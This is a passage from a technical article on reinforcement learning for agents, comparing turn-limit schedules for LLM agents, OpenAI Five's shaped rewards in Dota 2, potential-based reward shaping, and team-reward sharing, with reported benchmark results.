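Zhang and colleagues also used GRPO, which has no critic. If starting with few turns helps their agents, neither discounting nor an untrained critic can be the reason. But short attempts contain fewer actions, which makes each gradient estimate less noisy, and they take less compute to run.

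### Raising the limit during training

In *AgentGym-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced ScalingInter-RL, which limits the number of turns an agent can take and raises the limit during training. They trained agents to navigate websites, search for information, play digital games, act in simulated physical settings and do scientific tasks. The low limit at first is meant to make the agent master basic skills and simple tasks. The higher limit later lets it explore, drop shortcuts it has learned, and develop habits such as planning and reflection.

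This is close to the reasoning for annealing γ, but the concern here is exploration and stability rather than the weight of rewards. Xi and colleagues report that open models such as Qwen-2.5-7B improved by an average of 33.65 points with their training system, and that their agents matched or surpassed commercial models on 27 tasks. Those figures are for the system and the method together, so they don't show how much the growing limit contributed.

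Shen and colleagues proposed another schedule in 2025 as part of test-time interaction scaling (TTI), a method for agents that navigate websites. At each stage, the limit on turns is a larger multiple of the first limit, up to a maximum. According to Zhang and colleagues, this schedule worked better than a fixed limit or one that grew by one turn per stage. With a fixed limit of 30 turns, the agent wasted steps early in training and did worse than with a shorter limit.

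Zhang and colleagues object that both methods keep raising the limit whether or not the agent can use the extra turns. Their method, Elastic Horizon, sets the limit from the lengths of the agent's last 100 successful attempts. It finds the length that 90% of them did not exceed, adds 10 turns to leave room for harder tasks, and moves the limit a tenth of the way towards that target. If the current limit is 15 turns and 90% of successes took at most 25, the target is 35 and the next limit is 17.

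Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on two sets of tasks. In AppWorld, an agent can use 457 commands to operate simulated versions of nine everyday applications, such as email and shopping. BFCL tests whether an agent can call the right functions over several turns. All agents trained for 200 updates. In the researchers' own implementations of ScalingInter-RL and TTI, the turn limit rose steadily from 10 to 50 under ScalingInter-RL, while under TTI it started at 15 and rose to 20, 30 and then 50, changing every 50 updates.

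| Turn limit in training | AppWorld, 7B model | BFCL, 7B model | AppWorld, 14B model | BFCL, 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 15 | 21.5% | 66.9% | 56.6% | 68.8% |
| Fixed at 50 | 31.1% | 60.4% | 65.8% | 64.1% |
| TTI | 37.3% | 55.8% | 60.1% | 70.5% |
| ScalingInter-RL | 36.2% | 69.1% | 67.5% | 70.2% |
| Elastic Horizon | 39.5% | 71.6% | 77.9% | 73.6% |

The figures are average success rates over eight attempts at each task (7B and 14B mean 7 and 14 billion parameters). A 15-turn limit was clearly too low for AppWorld. Halfway through training with Elastic Horizon's trajectory statistics, the median successful attempt took 14 turns and one in ten took more than 37, so a 15-turn limit would have ruled out nearly half of these successes.

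ScalingInter-RL beat the fixed limit of 50 in all four comparisons, by 2 to 9 points. TTI beat the fixed limit in two and lost to it in two. The 7B model's results are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of 2 to 5 points, and each of the 14B model's results comes from a single run, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

Another comparison in the same paper is less favourable to growing limits. On AppWorld with the 7B model, the fixed limit of 50 reached a peak success rate of 56.5%, almost the same as Elastic Horizon's 56.9%, while ScalingInter-RL reached 50.4% and TTI 49.5%. The two comparisons are hard to reconcile. The paper labels these peaks as averages over eight attempts, but elsewhere it gives 56.9% as Elastic Horizon's best-of-eight score, with only 49.2% for the fixed limit.

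In that second comparison, ScalingInter-RL also needed more computation to reach a 50% success rate. It processed about 74 million tokens (pieces of text) in training, compared with 50 million for the fixed limit of 50 and 36 million for Elastic Horizon. Starting with short attempts uses fewer tokens per update, but the total can still be higher if the agent then needs many more updates.

The evidence on whether a high turn limit from the start is harmful is also mixed. Zhang and colleagues quote a finding by Xi and colleagues that training with a large number of turns "quickly collapses", and they mark their own 50-turn run on BFCL with the 7B model as unstable. But when they trained separate agents with fixed limits from 10 to 80 turns, results were about the same for limits between 30 and 60 on AppWorld and between 20 and 50 on BFCL. Within those ranges, a higher limit mostly increased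 the compute used without making the agent worse.

Elastic Horizon's lead may depend on careful tuning. It scored 39.5% on AppWorld with the 10 extra turns, but 12.1% with 5, 25.9% with 15 and 33.1% with 20. Zhang and colleagues consider differences between neighbouring settings comparable to the variation between runs, but the 27-point gap between 5 and 10 extra turns is more than ten times the standard deviation they report for this method.

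Elastic Horizon can also lower the limit, which is the reverse of annealing. Zhang and colleagues started one run at 10 turns and another at 50, and in both cases the limit settled within the range where more turns no longer helped. They don't report how well the two agents performed, which would have helped show whether agents benefit from starting with few turns or only from ending with enough.

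## Does frequent reward fix the order? Shaped and win-only reward in Dota 2

Designers can lengthen the horizon or add rewards that arrive sooner. OpenAI did both, which makes it harder to explain why its agents learned to farm within hours. A last hit in the first minute helps to win the game, but it brings a reward within a second only because OpenAI chose to reward gold. If only winning were rewarded, the reward would come some 45 minutes later, as it would for any strategic choice in the opening. An agent trained that way might therefore learn its skills in a different order.

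### What OpenAI rewarded

Berner and colleagues added rewards to simplify credit assignment. They chose results that human players generally consider good and set the amounts at the start of the project, based on the team's own knowledge of the game. They later made only minor changes. These are the main rewards:

| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | The hero |
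| Gaining experience | 0.002 per unit | The hero |
| Gaining or losing health | Up to 2 for a full health bar | The hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6, on top of the gold and experience | The hero |
| Dying | −1 | The hero |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks in the enemy base | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying the enemy's main building | 5 for its health and 5 for the win | Every hero on the team |

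The separate reward for a kill was negative because a kill already brings so much gold and experience. The system also subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward. Otherwise, two copies of the agent might have found ways for both teams to earn more, perhaps by farming instead of fighting.

The agent could win more often without earning more shaped reward. While debugging, a team member set 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero, and the altered agent won about 55% of its games against the original. Berner and colleagues believe training had not produced this improvement because the shaped reward stayed about the same.

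### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Extra rewards can also teach the wrong behaviour. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described an agent rewarded for riding a bicycle towards a goal. It learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which extra rewards avoid this problem in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be a rough estimate of how promising the situation is. Moving from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

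F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

When we add up these rewards with discounting, each potential along the way appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. A cyclist that rides in a loop, for example, loses on the way back what it gained on the way out. If the potential is zero at the end of the game, the total is −Φ(s), whatever the agent does after s. Shaping therefore changes the return of every action in s by the same amount, so the best action stays the same.

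Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the original rewards, this is the only kind of change that is safe without further knowledge of the task. Any other change may make an inferior policy the best one under the new rewards.

Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent given potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial action values include the potential, Φ. The designer is in effect supplying a rough critic. If Φ rises when heroes group up, the agent gets credit for grouping before it has learned to predict that grouping leads to fallen towers.

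Potential-based shaping can therefore help an agent learn a useful value function sooner, but it can't correct a short-sighted objective, because it doesn't change the best policy for the γ in use. If the best policy under a 60-second horizon is to take last hits rather than prepare an attack, that remains the best policy after shaping.

OpenAI Five's rewards only loosely resembled potential-based shaping, and Berner and colleagues say that the guarantees of that method do not apply. They don't explain why, but the reward list suggests one reason. A hero keeps the reward for gold even after spending or losing the gold, so nothing later cancels it, and a last hit is worth 0.4 whether or not it helps to win. The original guarantee also covers only Markov decision processes, the standard model of a task with one decision-maker (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011), whereas Dota 2 has ten heroes.

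According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used direct rewards like these, without the guarantee. In Dota 2, such rewards gave the agent something to maximize even when its horizon was far too short for the win to matter. But they also made farming a goal in itself, so the early farming is weak evidence of what an agent rewarded only for winning would learn first.

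### Five heroes rewarded only for winning

Berner and colleagues tested this in a small run that rewarded only the result of the game. To their surprise, the agent learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, reaching a TrueSkill rating of 155 compared with the program's 100 to 105. However, it needed far more games than an agent trained with the shaped reward.

The researchers watched games played by the agent trained with win-only reward and thought that it played less effectively early in the game but had learned to coordinate fights near the end. We would expect this if agents first learn what is closest to the reward, because this agent's only reward came at the end of the game.

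Discounting explains little of this difference. The run started with a horizon of one hour (γ = 0.99996), so a win 45 minutes away kept nearly half its weight. Rarity explains even less, since every game has an opening and some end before the heroes reach full strength.

Noise and the value function are more likely explanations. The effect of an opening move on the result is mixed with the effects of some 20,000 later decisions by each hero, while far fewer decisions follow a fight in the last minute. The value function also has to learn which late positions lead to wins before it can use them to evaluate earlier ones.

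But fighting well late in the game may change the chance of winning more than farming well does, because heroes are much stronger by then and one lost fight can decide the game. An early gold lead is also of little use to a team that can't yet turn it into a win. Either could make the opening harder to learn than late fights, even if delay played no part.

The evidence is also thin. Berner and colleagues describe how the agent played after training, but they don't say when it learned each skill or which parts of its opening were weak. If last-hitting was one of the weak parts, that would suggest OpenAI Five learned it so early because of the reward for gold.

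The win-only run also differed from the shaped run in more than its reward. The shaped run had a horizon of 180 seconds, at which a win 45 minutes away has a weight of about 0.0000003. A win-only agent with that horizon would have had almost no incentive to play the opening well, so it made sense to lengthen the horizon to an hour. But a longer horizon also adds noise, which may account for some of the extra games the win-only agent needed. A third run with the shaped reward and a one-hour horizon would have helped separate the two effects.

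Removing the shaped reward also removed every reward given to a single hero. All five heroes now shared one reward for winning or losing, which may be why the agent learned to coordinate.

Some designers deliberately teach the end of a task first. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) describes a method that starts language-model agents near the end of successful attempts, gradually moves the starting point back, and then trains the agents on situations they reach by themselves. This lets an agent earn a reward after a few steps before it has to manage the whole task.

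### One hero rewarded only for winning

OpenAI had earlier tried win-only reward in the one-against-one game. Training took about ten times as long as usual and partly stalled in the middle, whereas progress with shaped reward was normally smooth. The agent reached a TrueSkill rating of 70, which OpenAI described as semi-professional level, compared with 90 for its best agent with shaped reward. (These ratings are for a different game and can't be compared with the five-a-side ratings.)

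The run confirms that frequent reward makes learning much faster, even without teammates to coordinate. It also shows that an agent can become good at a game that depends heavily on last hits and precise fighting without a specific reward for either. But OpenAI did not report which skills improved before the stall and which improved after it, or what horizon it used.

Creep blocking is a similar case. The two-against-two agent that learned it without a special reward still received the usual shaped rewards, so blocking could lead to a reward as soon as the next fight near its tower brought in gold. Frequent rewards can help an agent learn skills the designers never rewarded directly, because the next reward comes sooner.

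### Keeping the late game from dominating

To stop the late game from dominating training, OpenAI reduced every reward except the one for winning by 40% for each ten minutes played. A last hit at 45 minutes is therefore worth 0.04 points, so about 125 of them equal the 5 points for winning, compared with 12 or 13 at the start.

This weighting increases the share of training devoted to skills used early in the game, but it doesn't make their rewards arrive sooner. It may be part of the reason an agent learns the opening early in training. The weighting never applied to the reward for winning, so the win-only run had no such correction. Its opening may therefore have been weaker both because it had no early rewards and because the final reward was far away.

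### Sharing reward among teammates

With five heroes on a team, the effect of frequent rewards also depends on who receives them. Team spirit, τ, controls how much the heroes share:

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Here ρᵢ is the reward hero i earned, ρ̄ is the team's average and rᵢ is the reward used in training. With τ = 0, each hero keeps its own reward, and with τ = 1, all five receive the average.

A simple calculation shows how this affects learning. Suppose the heroes' other rewards vary independently and by the same amount. An action that raises only the hero's own reward has its effect multiplied by 1 − 0.8τ, because the hero also gets a fifth of the shared part. The variance of the reward is multiplied by

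(1 − 0.8τ)² + 4(τ/5)²

An action that raises every hero's reward equally, such as helping to take a tower, keeps its full effect at any τ. Dividing the variance by the square of the effect gives the number of samples needed, relative to τ = 0:

| Team spirit | Action that benefits only the hero | Action that benefits all five equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.02 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.40 |
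| 1 | 5 | 0.20 |

With full sharing (τ = 1), individual skills take five times as many samples to detect as with no sharing, and team skills take a fifth as many. Sharing half (τ = 0.5) requires only slightly more samples for individual skills and far fewer for team skills. But in real fights, the heroes' rewards tend to rise and fall together. If they did so perfectly, individual skills would need 2.8 times as many samples at τ = 0.5 and 25 times as many at τ = 1, and sharing would no longer help with team skills.

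This fits Berner and colleagues' experiment. Agents with no team spirit learned fastest up to a rating of about 125, and then agents that partly shared rewards overtook them. The researchers expect full sharing to be best later in training because it rewards what they ultimately want.

Sharing reward among teammates has a similar effect to giving later rewards more weight. A high γ mixes the result of an action with the results of later actions, and a high τ mixes it with the results of teammates' actions. Raising either setting means the agent can learn to value more than its own immediate reward, but its own small contribution becomes harder to detect. This is a reason to start with both settings low and raise them later, as OpenAI did.

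The experiment is also a reason not to attribute every "simple skills first" pattern to delay, because changing τ affects whether individual or team skills are easier to learn, even if every reward arrives immediately. But the ratings measure only how often an agent wins, so we can't tell from them whether individual skills came first.

### The same reward, earlier or later

*Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) defines three ways to reward language-model agents that would help separate the effect of a reward's timing from the effect of having the reward at all:

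- The agent receives a reward only for the final outcome.
- It also earns rewards for intermediate results, but receives everything as one total at the end.
- It receives each intermediate reward on the turn when it earns it.

The first two arrangements differ in what the designers reward, while the second and third differ only in when the agent receives the reward. In Dota 2, the second arrangement would give the agent its total reward for gold, kills and towers at the end of the game. If the agent still learned last hits first, the reason could not be that last hits are rewarded early.

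*ProCredit* (2026) comes close to this comparison. During training, the method measures progress by running the task's acceptance checks after intermediate steps. Giving credit on the turn when progress happened improved performance, but adding progress only to the score for the whole attempt did not. Reducing the credit for early turns hurt performance. This suggests that the timing of reward matters as well as what is rewarded, although the results cover final performance and not the order in which skills were learned.

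Frequent rewards help only if they are accurate and the algorithm uses them well. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026), a language model simulated the user and the tools and scored each turn. Training on these turn-level scores gave 33.0 on multi-turn tasks, compared with 35.6 when every turn shared one score for the whole attempt. The paper calls its turn-level method naive because the advantages need not average zero.

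Theory also links frequent reward to starting with short tasks. *h1* (2025) analyses a simplified model in which an agent must get every step of a task right. If reward comes only at the end, the signal-to-noise ratio falls exponentially with the number of steps, because almost every attempt fails. Training on gradually longer tasks avoids this, and in the model it is equivalent to rewarding every step of the long task. Both methods let the agent earn reward before it can complete the whole task, so either could help with exploration even if delayed reward did not itself hinder learning.

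### Do single steps improve first?

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, tracked performance on both single steps and whole tasks during training. In one task, DeepCoder-MT, the agent submits a program, sees which tests it fails and can revise it, for up to ten turns. They trained a small language model with GRPO and rewarded only the final outcome. At regular intervals, they also gave it the same set of situations, had it write the next program in each, and measured how many tests that program passed.

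The reward for whole tasks rose by 0.33 while the score for single steps fell by 0.10. If short-horizon skills came first, the next program should have improved before the agent got better at completing whole tasks. The results were similar on FrozenLake, where the agent crosses a grid to reach a goal.

The trained agent improved on the original model mainly in recovering from mistakes. It chose better actions than the original model in only 47% of ordinary DeepCoder-MT situations, but in 67% of situations that followed a deliberately introduced error. Its advantage also appeared later in an attempt, which is similar to the win-only Dota 2 agent's stronger late game.

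The language model could already program before this training, so the result doesn't show what an agent would learn first from nothing. The situations used to track single steps also came from the original model's attempts, so they may have been less familiar to the trained agent. Still, the order is the reverse of the usual claim, and the reward could explain why. An agent gets the same reward for solving the problem on its tenth program as on its first, so improving the first program adds little reward.

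More detailed credit helped on FrozenLake but hardly at all on BFCL, the function-calling test. The table shows how often the agent succeeded at least once in eight attempts, with a quarter of the usual turns and with the full number. GiGPO estimates credit for single steps by comparing attempts that pass through the same situation, and PPO uses a critic. BudgetMix, Zhu and colleagues' method, keeps the outcome-only reward but varies the turn limit at random during training.

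| Training method | FrozenLake, quarter | FrozenLake, all | BFCL, quarter | BFCL, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 61.6% | 3.0% | 26.4% |
| GRPO | 28.7% | 72.4% | 2.5% | 30.2% |
| GiGPO | 38.4% | 76.5% | 3.4% | 31.3% |
| PPO | 38.5% | 80.0% | 4.2% | 33.4% |
| GRPO with BudgetMix | 37.6% | 73.5% | 8.5% | 30.8% |

On FrozenLake, Zhu and colleagues could also calculate the exact value of every action. Rewarding the agent with these values improved its results with few turns too. On BFCL they could not calculate these values, and having a strong language model score each step was not a reliable substitute.

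BudgetMix improved early decisions without adding rewards. In a tenth of the training groups on DeepCoder-MT, it allowed only one program per task, so the first attempt decided the whole reward in those groups. The quality of single steps then held steady or rose slightly during training, while success on whole tasks kept improving.
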